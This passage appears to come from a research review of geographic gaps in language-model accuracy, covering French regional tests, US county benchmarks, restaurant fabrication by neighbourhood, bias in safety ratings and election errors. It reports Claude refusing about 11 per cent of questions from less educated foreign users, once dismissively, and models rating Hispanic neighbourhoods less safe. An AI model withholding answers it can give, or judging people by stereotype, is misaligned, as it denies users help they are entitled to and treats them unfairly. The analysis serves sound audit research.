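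One reason for the small gap is that the models knew little about any of these cities. The best result, by Llama-3.3-70B on New York, is only 17 points above random guessing, which leaves little room for scores to differ between cities.

The gap also depends on the type of question. On questions about which places exist, the seven models scored 47 per cent in the poorer cities and 44 per cent in the richer ones. On questions about how places relate to each other, such as whether one is near another, they scored 35 per cent in the poorer cities, which is worse than random guessing, and 39 per cent in the richer ones. The models may have done better on the first type in poorer cities because thinly mapped cities get easier questions. If volunteers have mapped only the most prominent places in Kabul, the questions will be about those places, while the questions about London can include any of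 its thousands of cafés.

### Between the regions of France

The most detailed comparison within one country comes from Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *CARTE*. They chose French documents from public institutions and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write 4,354 multiple-choice questions from them. A typical question is which industry was unusually common among mid-sized firms around the town of Oyonnax in 2011 (the answer is plastics). Each question has one correct option, three wrong ones and an "I don't know", which counts as wrong.

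Two volunteers checked a quarter of the questions and judged 88.8 per cent of them correct. Another model, Claude Opus 5, screened the rest using the volunteers' verdicts and comments. It also scored how specific each question was to its region, for instance by considering whether the answer would be the same elsewhere in France. After a second human check of the hardest questions, 3,132 remained, covering the 13 regions of metropolitan France and the country as a whole.

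The researchers tested 32 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The table gives the models' average score for each region, along with the score of the best model, Luciole-23B, which French developers trained mainly on French text.

| Region | Questions | Average of 32 models, per cent | Luciole-23B, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| France as a whole | 141 | 68.0 | 88.7 |
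| Île-de-France (Paris) | 324 | 63.5 | 81.2 |
| Corsica | 107 | 60.2 | 77.6 |
| Grand Est | 246 | 59.2 | 77.2 |
| Hauts-de-France | 190 | 57.3 | 81.6 |
| Brittany | 200 | 57.3 | 79.0 |
| Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes | 327 | 54.5 | 76.1 |
| Bourgogne-Franche-Comté | 329 | 54.4 | 72.9 |
| Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur | 331 | 54.3 | 70.1 |
| Nouvelle-Aquitaine | 240 | 53.1 | 74.2 |
| Normandy | 204 | 53.1 | 73.0 |
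| Pays de la Loire | 144 | 52.8 | 72.2 |
| Occitanie | 212 | 51.9 | 72.2 |
| Centre-Val de Loire | 137 | 51.7 | 65.0 |

The capital region leads neighboring Centre-Val de Loire by 12 points. For Luciole-23B the gap is 16 points, and the model is wrong almost twice as often about Centre-Val de Loire as about the capital region. Corsica comes second despite having the smallest population of the 13 regions. Its own language and unusual history may lead people to write about it more than its population would suggest, and may also make wrong options easier to rule out.

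Almeida Carneiro and colleagues divide the models into French, European and general multilingual families and find a stable order of regions. The same five regions lead in all three families, with Île-de-France first, but each family has a different region in last place. The researchers attribute the pattern to how well the training data covers each region.

But all the models answered the same questions, so if the ones about Centre-Val de Loire happened to be harder, every model family would do badly there, whatever was in its training data. Kandpal and colleagues ruled out this explanation for their trivia questions, but nobody has done the same for the French regions.

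The published scores vary by topic, which allows a partial check of whether the mix of questions contributes to the gaps between regions. Models scored highest on institutions and government, averaging 68 per cent, followed by social conditions and infrastructure. They scored lowest on demography, at 50 per cent, and on regional planning, agriculture and history, at 51 or 52 per cent. Demography makes up 15 per cent of the questions about Centre-Val de Loire and 5 per cent of those about Île-de-France, which has a larger share of questions about institutions.

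If each region scored the average for its mix of topics, Île-de-France would get 57.6 per cent and Centre-Val de Loire 55.7. Topic mix, the most obvious alternative explanation, therefore accounts for about 2 points of the 12-point gap. Differences in difficulty between questions on the same topic could still explain some of the rest.

Chance matters more for the smaller differences. A score of 65 per cent on 137 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Averaging over 32 models reduces the effect of chance in their answers, but not in which questions the researchers collected. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the order of the eight regions between 51 and 55 per cent means very little.

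It is also unclear how much of the gap remains in larger models, because Almeida Carneiro and colleagues tested three but give no regional scores for them. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered about 95 per cent of all questions correctly, although it may have benefited because an earlier Gemini model wrote them. The other two models, both from another developer, scored 85 to 87 per cent. Gemini made so few errors that its regional gap in percentage points is probably smaller, but the ratio between the regions' error rates may not be.

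### Language and official statistics

In comparisons between countries, a lack of knowledge is hard to separate from a lack of English text. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran asked everything in English, although much of the writing about Asia and Africa is in other languages. They acknowledge that their regional gaps cannot be attributed to either cause alone. Asking in local languages would not solve the problem, since models might then misread the questions. The city comparison has a similar weakness, since some answer options for Beijing are in Chinese characters and options for other cities also use local names.

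France is a better test in this respect because the researchers asked about every region in French. A small set of questions covers regional vocabulary and expressions, including 17 about Centre-Val de Loire and 17 about Île-de-France. Models did especially badly on those about Centre-Val de Loire, but leaving out the set only reduces the gap from 12 points to 10, so regional language explains only a little of it.

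Official statistics can also create false gaps. A country that has not held a census for twenty years has only estimates of its population, and a model may give one published estimate while the researchers use another. Sources conflict even in France, which has good statistics. Reviewers for Almeida Carneiro and colleagues rechecked 190 questions that almost every model had got wrong and threw out 41, mostly because statistical sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible. Such questions are probably more common in countries with weaker statistics, and they count as model errors unless someone checks them by hand.

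How a test scores numbers can have a similar effect. Suppose a model overestimates carbon dioxide emissions per person by 0.1 tonnes. That is an error of 100 per cent for a poor country that emits 0.1 tonnes per person, but less than 1 per cent for a rich country that emits 15 tonnes. A test that averages percentage errors could therefore show a large gap between rich and poor countries even if the model's errors in tonnes were equal. Measuring errors in tonnes would favour the poor country, because small quantities leave less room for large errors. Comparing both scores would show how much of a gap depends on the scoring method.

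### From a national average to a village

A good average score on questions about a country is little guide to a model's accuracy about its villages. A model can correctly give a country's population and main exports but have no information about the clinic in one of its small towns. The French results show a drop even at the regional level, with an average score of 68 per cent for questions about France as a whole and a lower score for every region.

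A model's average accuracy can rank two countries in the wrong order for people who live in villages. Suppose four fifths of the questions about each country are about its cities. If the model answers 90 per cent of city questions and 50 per cent of village questions correctly for the first country, the average is 82 per cent. If it gets 80 per cent and 75 per cent right for the second, the average is 79 per cent. The first country looks better documented, but the model answers questions about its villages wrongly twice as often.

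Regional averages, like national ones, can hide differences between urban and rural places. Île-de-France contains farming villages as well as Paris, and Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur contains both Marseille and remote Alpine valleys, but Almeida Carneiro and colleagues do not report urban and rural places separately. Bhagat and colleagues included places with little more than 1,000 inhabitants, but they averaged the results by country, so a village in Kenya and the centre of Nairobi count towards the same figure.

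## Do models know less about rural counties than about cities?

In 2023, Kim, Lee and colleagues asked GPT-4, then the strongest model behind ChatGPT, the same questions about environmental justice in each of the 3,108 counties of the contiguous United States. Environmental justice concerns whether pollution falls mainly on poor communities and communities of colour. *Exploring the limitations in how ChatGPT introduces environmental justice issues* reports that GPT-4 gave local details for only 515 counties, about 17 per cent. For the other 2,593, it explained the subject only in general terms. Virginia Tech's press release, *Researchers use environmental justice questions to reveal geographic biases in ChatGPT*, gives the total as 3,018 in one place, but the two county counts add up to 3,108.

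In the researchers' regression, sparsely populated counties, poorer counties and counties with a larger share of white residents were less likely to get local details. According to Virginia Tech, more than 90 per cent of people in Idaho and New Hampshire lived in counties that got none, compared with fewer than 1 per cent in California and Delaware.

Being rural can't explain all of this. Ada County, which contains Boise, has more than a quarter of Idaho's population, so it must be one of the counties for which GPT-4 offered nothing specific. Delaware has only three counties, and GPT-4 must have given local details for all of them, including Kent County, which has less than half as many people as Ada County. Delaware's long history of chemical manufacturing may have given the model more to learn from.

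The study measured whether GPT-4 offered local details, not whether they were true, so a response that named an invented landfill would have counted as more specific than an honest "I don't know". Some counties may have no well-known dispute over pollution, and a general response would be right for them. This could explain the result for white residents, since the subject is partly about harm to communities of colour. That result is weak evidence that models know less about white counties in general.

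Kim later studied AI-generated images of places in Virginia and Washington, D.C. Virginia Tech's *Research at a glance* (2026) reports that the images were closer to the real place in larger cities. The images of Blacksburg, a university town, left out the distinctive local stone on the campus buildings. Long-term residents were more critical of the images than newcomers were, so an outsider checking a model's answers about a small town may well miss mistakes.

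*Big City Bias* (Campanella and van der Goot, 2024) compared models' answers with real data on salaries, employers and commuting times in 384 US metro areas. Performance was more than 300 per cent worse in the ten smallest areas than in the ten largest. Because the study covered only metro areas, it shows a difference between large and small cities in models from early 2024 or before, and leaves out the remote counties where documentation is probably thinnest.

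### How *LocalBench* was built

*LocalBench*, the test of 14,782 questions about 526 counties, covers rural places as well as cities. Gao and colleagues took its questions from three kinds of source. One is official statistics, for which they sampled 60 urban, 60 "suburban" and 60 rural counties and wrote one question per county for each of 34 indicators, or 6,120 questions in all. Half of these ask for a number, and the rest ask for a comparison, such as how one county's unemployment rate compares with another's.

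Another 4,662 questions come from articles that 313 local news outlets published between April 2020 and December 2021. The last 4,000 come from threads posted on local Reddit forums between January 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI's o3 model used each article or thread to write a question with a single verifiable answer. Its instructions included example questions, such as which consulting firm a city hired to evaluate its zoning.

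A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then checked every news and Reddit question against nine criteria. For example, a question had to be specific to the county and neither trivial nor impossibly difficult. If a question failed, o3 got feedback and up to three more attempts. About 95 per cent eventually passed, and the researchers discarded the rest. Two people reviewed 500 of the questions and mostly agreed with the automatic checks.

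The researchers ran each model three times and averaged the scores. The table shows the closed-book results for all 11 models, with numerical answers scored using the 2 per cent margin and all other answers scored by the second model.

| Model | Non-numerical questions, per cent correct | Numerical questions, per cent correct | Numerical questions answered, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 12.8 | 100.0 |
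| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 6.2 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43.7 | 8.4 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2 | 7.5 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7 | 7.1 | 97.3 |
| GPT-4o | 32.8 | 6.2 | 39.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.0 | 2.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.7 | 4.9 | 99.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 27.5 | 4.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 27.3 | 6.6 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.9 | 3.1 | 75.2 |

The best scores in the paper's abstract are higher, at 56.8 and 15.5 per cent, but they come from models with web search. All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

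GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have the same score on numerical questions, although GPT-4o left 60 per cent of them unanswered. If the score counts unanswered questions as wrong, GPT-4o was right on about 16 per cent of the questions it answered, the highest rate in the table. It would have given a wrong number for about a third of all the questions, compared with 94 per cent for GPT-4.1.

*Collective Narrative Grounding* (Gao, Yousufi and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) later sorted 1,000 wrong answers from *LocalBench* by cause. It attributed 31.8 per cent to missing facts, 23.4 per cent to cultural misunderstanding, 12.4 per cent to geographic confusion and 9.1 per cent to facts from the wrong time. The geographic confusion figure is a rough guide to how often models mix places up, though it covers more than shared names. The paper does not report whether the causes differ between rural and urban counties.

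### What the numerical scores mean

The very low scores on numerical questions are partly due to the choice of indicators. Ten of the 34 are rates of businesses without paid employees per 1,000 residents, most of which cover only one industry each, such as mining or education. These figures appear in government tables, but people rarely write them out in sentences. A model that can't recall them might still answer many other questions about the county correctly.

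The 2 per cent margin is also strict. If a county's median household income is $60,000, an answer of $62,000 counts as wrong, though it would be good enough for most purposes. Newer models would probably still fail many such questions. In *Same Place, Different Answer*, Shah, Joshi and Joshi (2026) asked models for the population of 30 census tracts, areas about the size of a neighbourhood, in Cook County, Illinois, which contains Chicago. The typical error was 25 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 15 per cent for the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol.

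These answers were estimates rather than memorized figures. None of the tract figures from GPT-6.1 Sol or Grok 4.7, the two models the researchers studied most closely, exactly matched any of four published figures for the tract. A simple regression on land area, fitted to the rest of Cook County, also had a typical error of 15 per cent. A model can therefore give a reasonable population figure for an area without having learned anything specific to it.

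Estimates of this kind tend to make unusual places look ordinary. Among the 89 smaller areas within the tracts, a tenfold difference in real population corresponded to a fourfold difference in GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and a 2.2-fold difference in Grok 4.7's. If models estimate county populations in the same way, they will overestimate those of the smallest counties. That is a guess, because Shah and colleagues tested no rural areas, and a county's population appears in far more documents than a tract's.

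The marking rule in *LocalBench* may favour rural counties on some questions, such as the number of public libraries. If a rural county has two, a model that knows nothing about the county has a fair chance of guessing right, whereas if an urban county has 80, only 79, 80 and 81 count as correct. In a remote county, the share of workers who use public transport may be zero. The model then has to answer exactly zero, but that is also an easy guess.

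### The missing comparison in *LocalBench*

The *LocalBench* paper gives the number of questions for each group of counties (3,793 rural, 4,166 "suburban" and 6,823 urban), but not the models' accuracy for each group. It is therefore evidence that models from 2025 did badly on local questions about US counties in general, but not that they did worse on rural ones. Gao and colleagues have published the questions, so other researchers could test models on them and compare the groups.

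A fair comparison of rural and urban counties has to account for their different mixes of questions. Both groups have the same number of official-statistics questions, but urban counties have 4,783 questions from news and Reddit, while rural counties have 1,753. Numerical questions, the hardest kind, therefore make up about 27 per cent of the rural questions and 15 per cent of the urban ones. If GPT-4.1 were equally accurate about rural and urban counties on each kind of question, the mix of questions alone would still give it an overall score of 36 per cent for rural counties and 41 per cent for urban ones.

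The requirement for complete data favours better-documented counties and left only about a fifth of US counties to sample from. A county needed figures for everything from fertilised cropland to apartment building permits, and statistical agencies often withhold figures for small places to protect the privacy of individual farms and businesses.

### A gap that changes direction

Gao and Thebault-Spieker compared urban and rural places in *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, using more than 12,000 questions from official statistics, local news and social media. Models answered news questions better for urban places but social media questions better for rural ones. The abstract doesn't give the size of either gap. It describes the rural answers to news questions as having lower "semantic depth", which may mean that they were vaguer rather than more often wrong.

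Across all kinds of places, models did better on questions from informal social media posts than on questions from professionally edited news, and better on concrete, physical subjects than on a community's relationships and ways of thinking.

An overall comparison of cities with rural areas therefore depends on how many questions come from each source. Suppose a model is 10 points better on cities in news questions and 6 points worse on cities in social media questions. With equal numbers of both, the model is 2 points better on cities overall. If three quarters of the questions come from social media, the same model is 2 points worse on cities.

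The result for news fits the earlier finding that models recall often-repeated facts better. When a city closes a bridge, several newspapers and television stations report it, other sites repeat the story, and somebody may add it to Wikipedia. A bridge closure in a remote county may appear in only one weekly newspaper.

The result for social media is harder to explain. Gao and Thebault-Spieker attribute it to the slang and complicated conversations of densely populated areas. Alternatively, the urban questions may be about more obscure things. *LocalBench* used only Reddit posts with a score of at least five, which is roughly the number of votes for a post minus the number against. A post about one broken traffic light can reach that score on a forum with hundreds of thousands of members, but on a forum with a few hundred, a post probably has to concern something much of the community cares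 about, such as a wildfire or the closure of the only hospital. If the later study used a similar cut-off, its rural questions may have been easier than its urban ones.

Timing could also matter. The news articles in *LocalBench* are from 2020 and 2021, so the models could have learned their contents. The Reddit threads begin in January 2024, after GPT-4o's training data ends, so GPT-4o could answer questions about them only from older information or by making a sensible guess. A city's extra news coverage is little help with events after training. This would explain why the models are no better on cities than on rural counties in the social media questions, but for them to be worse on cities, the city questions must also be harder to guess.

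Researchers could test these explanations by asking the same question about every place, such as which hospital is closest to the county courthouse. They could also give people the original article or thread, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia, and see whether people find the rural questions easier too. Without such a check, the social media result may not show that models know rural areas better than cities.

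### Are these the questions residents ask?

A test built from local news can only include questions about a rural county if somebody reports on it. Roughly half of US counties have one news outlet or none, according to Talking Points Memo's *Wealthier, Urban Americans Have Access To More Local News*, and wealthier people and those in or near metro areas have better access. Pew Research Center found that people in urban communities are more likely than others to say that local news media mostly cover the area where they live. The *LocalBench* news questions come from 313 outlets, about one for every ten counties. The rural counties in such a test are probably those with an unusually active local press.

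Even in those counties, the news is a poor source for what people need to know. Newspapers report what has changed or gone wrong. They may report that a clinic has opened, but not that it is open every Tuesday and Thursday. A resident is more likely to ask about the clinic's hours than about the firm that reviewed the zoning rules.

To protect privacy, the *LocalBench* quality checks also reject any news or Reddit question that includes a telephone number, an address or a person's name. This is sensible for Reddit material, but it excludes some of the most useful local facts, such as where the clinic is, which number to call and who the county sheriff is.

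Questions based on residents' stories can be difficult for models even when the place is a big city. For *Collective Narrative Grounding*, researchers held three workshops in Atlanta, where 24 residents marked places on a large map and told stories about them. The researchers turned the stories into questions and put 20 of the more factual ones to GPT-5 without giving it any documents. Four answers were fully correct, twelve were partly correct or vague, and most of the others were wrong, often because the model named the wrong local official, mixed up nearby places or gave outdated details of an event.

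Twenty questions from one city are far too few for a precise estimate, and the workshops took place at a university, so the participants may not be typical of Atlanta residents. But Atlanta is very well documented, and GPT-5 was a leading model when the researchers tested it. Even a large amount of text about a place doesn't necessarily include what its residents know. A similar exercise in a remote county would show whether the problem is worse there.

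Testing models with news questions could make the rural gap look smaller or larger than it is. A rural event that makes the news is better documented than most facts about the county, so a model may do worse on everyday questions and the true gap may be larger. But some everyday questions are easier in a small place. If a county has one hospital and one high school, it is usually clear which hospital or school a resident means.

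Collecting real questions from chatbot users would help, but a random sample would mostly concern cities. According to Axios' *AI adoption splits along urban-rural lines* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's county-level data, 16.2 per cent of rural residents use AI, about half the rate in large urban areas. Researchers would therefore have to collect extra questions from rural areas.

### Newer tests and other countries

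A more recent test, *CIVI* (2026), uses questions that people might plausibly ask about government, although it lets models search the web. Average accuracy fell from 65.6 per cent on federal questions to 56.7 per cent on municipal ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 dropped 22.5 points, while GPT-5.4 did slightly better on municipal questions. The result suggests that most models have more trouble with local information, but it doesn't show the same for rural information, because municipal questions can be about New York as well as villages.

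The closest equivalent outside the United States is the French regional test by Almeida Carneiro and colleagues. Its results don't follow population density, since Corsica, the most thinly populated region of metropolitan France, came second only to the Paris region.

American results may not apply elsewhere. In countries without detailed local statistics, or bots to copy them into Wikipedia, a model may have much less training data about rural areas, and the gap in accuracy between villages and cities could be considerably larger.

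## Are answers worse for poor or minority-majority neighbourhoods?

A well-documented city can still contain neighbourhoods that few people write about. The largest study of differences within cities is the restaurant test by Chen and colleagues, which covers 304 neighbourhoods: 88 in Houston, 77 in Chicago, 71 in New York, 42 in San Francisco and 26 in Boston. Invented restaurants were linked more strongly to thin documentation than to low income, and the results do not cover race.

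### Restaurants in five cities

The researchers asked five models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-6 Luna, Llama-3.3-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash) to recommend ten restaurants within 5 kilometres of a neighbourhood's centre. Each request gave the neighbourhood's name and coordinates and described a user by age, sex, income and whether the person lived there. The researchers used all 320 combinations of these traits for every neighbourhood, which made 486,400 closed-book queries across the five models. A second test, in which the models chose from a list of real restaurants, brought the total to 972,800.

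Chen and colleagues merged two business directories from 2024 to find out which restaurants existed. A program ignored capitals and punctuation, scored how similar each suggested name was to the names of real restaurants in the area, and accepted a match at 0.9 or above, where 1 means identical. On average, 31.1 per cent of the names had no match. Adding Yelp listings from 2026 hardly changed which neighbourhoods had high rates of unmatched names (the correlation was 0.986), so an outdated directory doesn't explain the differences between neighbourhoods.

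The 31.1 per cent is the share of distinct restaurant names that were invented, with each name counted once however often it appeared. The share of invented names in a typical answer can be much lower. Suppose a model recommends the same nine real restaurants to all 320 users and invents a different tenth one each time. Each user sees one invented name in ten, but 320 of the 329 distinct names are invented, a fabrication rate of 97 per cent. The researchers also instructed the models to return only names, so an answer that followed the instructions could not include a warning that the model lacked information about the area.

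The matching may also exaggerate how much worse the answers are for neighbourhoods with few restaurants. Because the models gave no addresses, an invented "Mario's Pizza" could easily match a real restaurant in a district with thousands of them, but probably not in a district with two hundred. If a model can name few restaurants in a quiet district, it may list a real one from across town, which counts as fabricated.

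### Which neighbourhoods get invented restaurants?

Chen and colleagues ran a regression on the 286 neighbourhoods with complete data to estimate how the fabrication rate changes with each characteristic when the others stay the same. The regression also allows for differences between cities and between models. The table shows the change in the fabrication rate for an increase of one standard deviation in each characteristic, roughly the difference between an average neighbourhood and one clearly above average. The changes are shown in percentage points because the small standard errors imply that the results are in the original units.

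| Characteristic | Change in fabrication rate | Change in omission rate |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to restaurants within 5 km | −9.8 | −0.9 |
| Share of residents with a bachelor's degree | −5.3 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Yelp reviews of a typical restaurant within 5 km | −2.9 | −0.4 |
| Population density | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Mix of income levels | −0.1 (not significant) | +0.3 |
| Share of workers who walk to work | +1.8 | −0.1 (not significant) |
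| Median household income | +4.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Number of restaurants within 5 km | Not included | +5.2 |

Most of the fabrication results fit the idea that models invent more where people have written less. When the other variables in the regression are held equal, models invent more restaurants in richer neighbourhoods, which doesn't fit the claim that poor areas fare worse. The researchers suggest this may be because affluent districts have niche restaurants with little online presence, but they did not test that explanation.

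However, rich neighbourhoods usually also have more graduates, and the effects of income and education nearly cancel out. A neighbourhood one standard deviation above average in both would have a fabrication rate only 0.9 points lower. If poor neighbourhoods also attract fewer diners, there is less information about their restaurants online and models invent more, but the regression counts that difference as an effect of visits, not poverty.

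The regression therefore does not show that models are more accurate about poor areas. Chen and colleagues do not report the simple comparison of fabrication rates in poor and rich neighbourhoods that would be needed to show this. Their maps suggest that the answer varies by city. In Boston and Chicago, fabrication broadly follows existing inequality between neighbourhoods, with Chicago divided between the North Side and the South and West Sides. In New York, rates are lowest in Manhattan; in Houston, they rise with distance from the centre; and in San Francisco, they are more scattered.

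Poor areas probably fare worse in Boston and Chicago, but low income is generally a poor predictor of fabrication. The regression estimates that models would invent fewer restaurants for a poor neighbourhood with a busy, much-reviewed restaurant street than for a rich one where hardly anyone eats out. All five cities are large and have many restaurants, and Chen and colleagues caution that smaller cities may be different.

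### Why the omission rate is so high

The models never mentioned 94.2 per cent of the real restaurants within 5 kilometres, whichever profile was asking. Much of this is due to the limit on how many names they could give. A model that gives 320 answers of ten names each can name at most 3,200 restaurants, so in an area with 6,000 it would miss at least 47 per cent even if it never repeated or invented a name.

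Models often name the same restaurants repeatedly, since similar users tend to get similar lists. A model that names 150 different real restaurants omits half the restaurants in an area with 300 and 97.5 per cent in an area with 6,000. This is why the number of restaurants is by far the strongest predictor of omission, and a high omission rate may only mean that a neighbourhood has many restaurants. Among neighbourhoods with the same number of restaurants, omission is slightly higher where there are fewer visits and reviews, and income makes no detectable difference.

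The 5-kilometre radius could also hide large differences between adjacent neighbourhoods. A circle of that size covers 79 square kilometres, about two thirds of San Francisco's land area, and two circles centred 2 kilometres apart share three quarters of their area. A model that has learned nothing about the restaurants in a poor neighbourhood can therefore get full marks by naming famous ones in the rich neighbourhood next to it.

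The overlap also affects the regression. Visits and reviews describe the whole circle the model was asked about, while income, education and density describe only the neighbourhood in the middle. This mismatch probably makes income look less important than it is. Because neighbouring circles contain many of the same restaurants, the 286 neighbourhoods are not independent tests, and the published error margins are too narrow.

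### Racial and ethnic composition

The regression doesn't include racial or ethnic composition. Many of Chicago's majority-Black neighbourhoods are on the South and West Sides, where the models invented more restaurants, but a map can't separate the effect of race from those of education or restaurant visits.

No published study seems to have tested whether language models answer factual questions, such as where the nearest clinic is, as accurately for majority-Black or Hispanic areas as for similar white areas. The county study by Kim and colleagues included race, but it did not check whether GPT-4's local details were true.

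*Large Language Models for Understanding Spatial Experience?* (Lin, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test. It compares GPT-4o's boundaries for Chicago neighbourhoods with those drawn by residents. The residents named their neighbourhoods and drew the boundaries, which gave 4,529 usable drawings for 127 neighbourhoods. Lin then gave GPT-4o the same names and asked for the addresses of each neighbourhood's corners. For most neighbourhoods, GPT-4o's boundaries overlapped with the residents' by more than half, but they were less likely to include areas with lower population density or higher shares of non-White and Hispanic residents.

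This resembles an omission rate for land, since the model leaves out areas that residents count as part of a neighbourhood. But neighbourhood boundaries have no ground truth, and the boundaries residents gave varied much more than GPT-4o's did across repeated runs. The result also comes from only one city and one model, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

Minority neighbourhoods may not be sparsely documented. Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, counted how often the names of 186 neighbourhoods in Chicago and Los Angeles appear in Dolma, a public collection of training text. In Chicago, names appeared slightly more often where more residents were Black (a correlation of 0.16). In Los Angeles, the counts were unrelated to the share of Hispanic residents (−0.02), although Wikipedia articles on neighbourhoods with a larger Hispanic share had fewer readers (−0.34).

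Counting how often a neighbourhood's name appears is a crude way to measure how well it is documented. The count includes mentions of other places with the same name, and a neighbourhood that often appears in crime reports may still have very little text about its clinics. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will be less accurate about a neighbourhood because its residents are Black or Hispanic.

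Nguyen and Lin's main experiment concerns judgement rather than factual accuracy. They asked seven models to rate, from 1 to 10, how safe it is to walk alone at night in each neighbourhood. If two Los Angeles neighbourhoods had the same crime rate and income, but one was 11 per cent Hispanic and the other 78 per cent, GPT-4o-mini would rate the second 1.14 points lower. When the models got only coordinates, most gave nearly the same rating everywhere, so the penalty comes from what they associate with the neighbourhood's name.

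The penalty tended to be larger in models with more knowledge of the city's geography, though seven models are too few to establish a trend. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) also measures bias in recommendations, testing whether models steer people looking for housing towards or away from zip codes based on the racial make-up of those areas.

### Tribal lands

The evidence on tribal lands is a single case study. In *Caveat Promptor*, Lam and Tucker (2026) describe using AI to help write a report on internet access across 706 tribal areas. In December 2025 they asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a short description of each area. For the Havasupai, it mentioned the Grand Canyon and turquoise waterfalls. In their own description, Lam and Tucker noted that the land is accessible only by helicopter, on horseback or on foot, which matters a great deal for laying cable there.

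The model's descriptions were mostly vague or irrelevant rather than false. Lam and Tucker acknowledge that their first prompt didn't mention internet access. When they added detailed instructions and examples, the descriptions became more relevant, so the prompt was part of the problem. They did not calculate an error rate or ask for similar descriptions of non-tribal areas, so the case can't show whether models are less accurate about tribal lands than about other remote places.

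### What a valid test would need

A valid test of whether accuracy varies with a neighbourhood's racial makeup would ask the same questions about every neighbourhood, on behalf of the same user, and check the answers against equally good reference data. Equally good data is hard to get because directories may miss more small businesses in immigrant neighbourhoods than elsewhere.

The test would also have to compare neighbourhoods that differ in race but are otherwise similar, which can be difficult. Nguyen and Lin tried to do this by pairing neighbourhoods with similar crime rates but different racial make-up. In Chicago, the share of Black residents and the violent crime rate are so closely correlated (0.75) that they found only eight usable pairs, too few for a clear result. In Los Angeles, they found 28 pairs that differed in their share of Hispanic residents, and all seven models rated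 the more Hispanic neighbourhoods as less safe.

Neighbourhoods matched on one characteristic can still differ in others. In the Chicago pairs, the neighbourhoods with more Black residents were still considerably poorer. For a test of accuracy, the important characteristics to match would be income, education, population density and the number of clinics or restaurants.

Whether to match neighbourhoods on text footprint as well depends on the purpose. Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly for majority-Black neighbourhoods and 70 per cent for others, but the gap disappears among neighbourhoods with equally large text footprints. Documentation would then account for the gap, so a study of causes needs the matched comparison. An audit of the service people receive needs the unmatched comparison, because people asking about majority-Black neighbourhoods would still get worse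 answers.

Counties may be easier to match than the neighbourhoods of one segregated city, because both metro and nonmetro areas have majority-minority counties. Researchers could make a first comparison by adding census data on race to the *LocalBench* questions.

### When the user changes instead of the place

Residents of a poor neighbourhood may also get worse answers because of what a model infers about them. To test this, Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed short biographies of imaginary users before 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. None of the questions were about the user's neighbourhood, so a lack of documentation about it can't explain the results.

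The researchers tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B. On the questions about misconceptions, all three were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native English speakers. The drops were smaller on the science questions, where GPT-4's drop for less educated users was not statistically significant. MIT News' *Study* overstates the results by reporting significant drops for all three models on both sets of questions.

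The effect of nationality was less consistent. When users were highly educated, Claude was clearly less accurate for Iranians than for Americans or Chinese users, while the other two models were about equally accurate for all three groups. The differences between countries were larger among less educated users.

Claude also refused to answer almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. In one refusal it described a question as "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It answered the same questions for other users, so it was withholding answers it could give.

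Another experiment suggests that a model can have the relevant knowledge even when its answers are less accurate. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Llama-3.3-70B's answers changed with the user's stated identity, while the facts stored inside the model remained almost equally easy to detect. The paper proposes removing irrelevant personal details from the question before the model answers. This can't help when the model never learned the fact, such as a clinic's hours.

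The biographies in the MIT study were often caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and people rarely introduce themselves to a chatbot this way. The three models tested are all from 2024 or earlier. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested five newer models on everyday decisions, such as where to run a generator, and checked whether the answers left out essential information. Describing the user as poor, less educated or a second-language speaker of English made hardly any difference. This is encouraging, although the test measured omissions rather than wrong answers.

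A user's location can affect answers in both ways, because it gives the model information about both the person and the place. Many chatbots receive the location automatically. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave models a user's country along with requests unrelated to geography. Claude Sonnet 4.6 brought the country into as many as 16 per cent of its answers, compared with almost none when it had no location.

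A user's location helps with a question about the nearest clinic because it shows which Washington County the user means. But if researchers change only the location in the user's profile, they can't tell whether a worse answer comes from missing facts about the county or from assumptions about the people who live there. Naming the county in the question and leaving the profile blank would isolate the effect of missing facts.

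## How reliable are answers about local services and procedures, and does this vary by place?

A model can answer a question with another county's rules even when the question names the right county. The procedure for getting a court hearing can differ between neighboring counties and change from year to year, even if the courthouse stays in the same building. Elections are the best-tested example. In the United States, registration deadlines, postal voting rules and polling places depend on the state, county or precinct. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) warns that a voter who gets an answer for the wrong state or year can miss a deadline.

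### Similar rules, old rules and exceptions

Neighbouring jurisdictions often have nearly the same rules, so a model can be right most of the time by giving the most common rule everywhere. If 30 states closed voter registration before election day and 20 did not, a model that always said registration closes before election day would be wrong about those 20.

A January 2024 test may have shown models doing this. Election officials and AI experts questioned five leading models for the AI Democracy Projects, a research collaboration. The Associated Press (2024) reports that four of the five were wrong about same-day voter registration in Nevada, which allows it. The AI Democracy Projects' *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) reports that none of the five correctly said that Texas bans campaign clothing at polling places. GPT-4 said that Texas law did not prohibit it.

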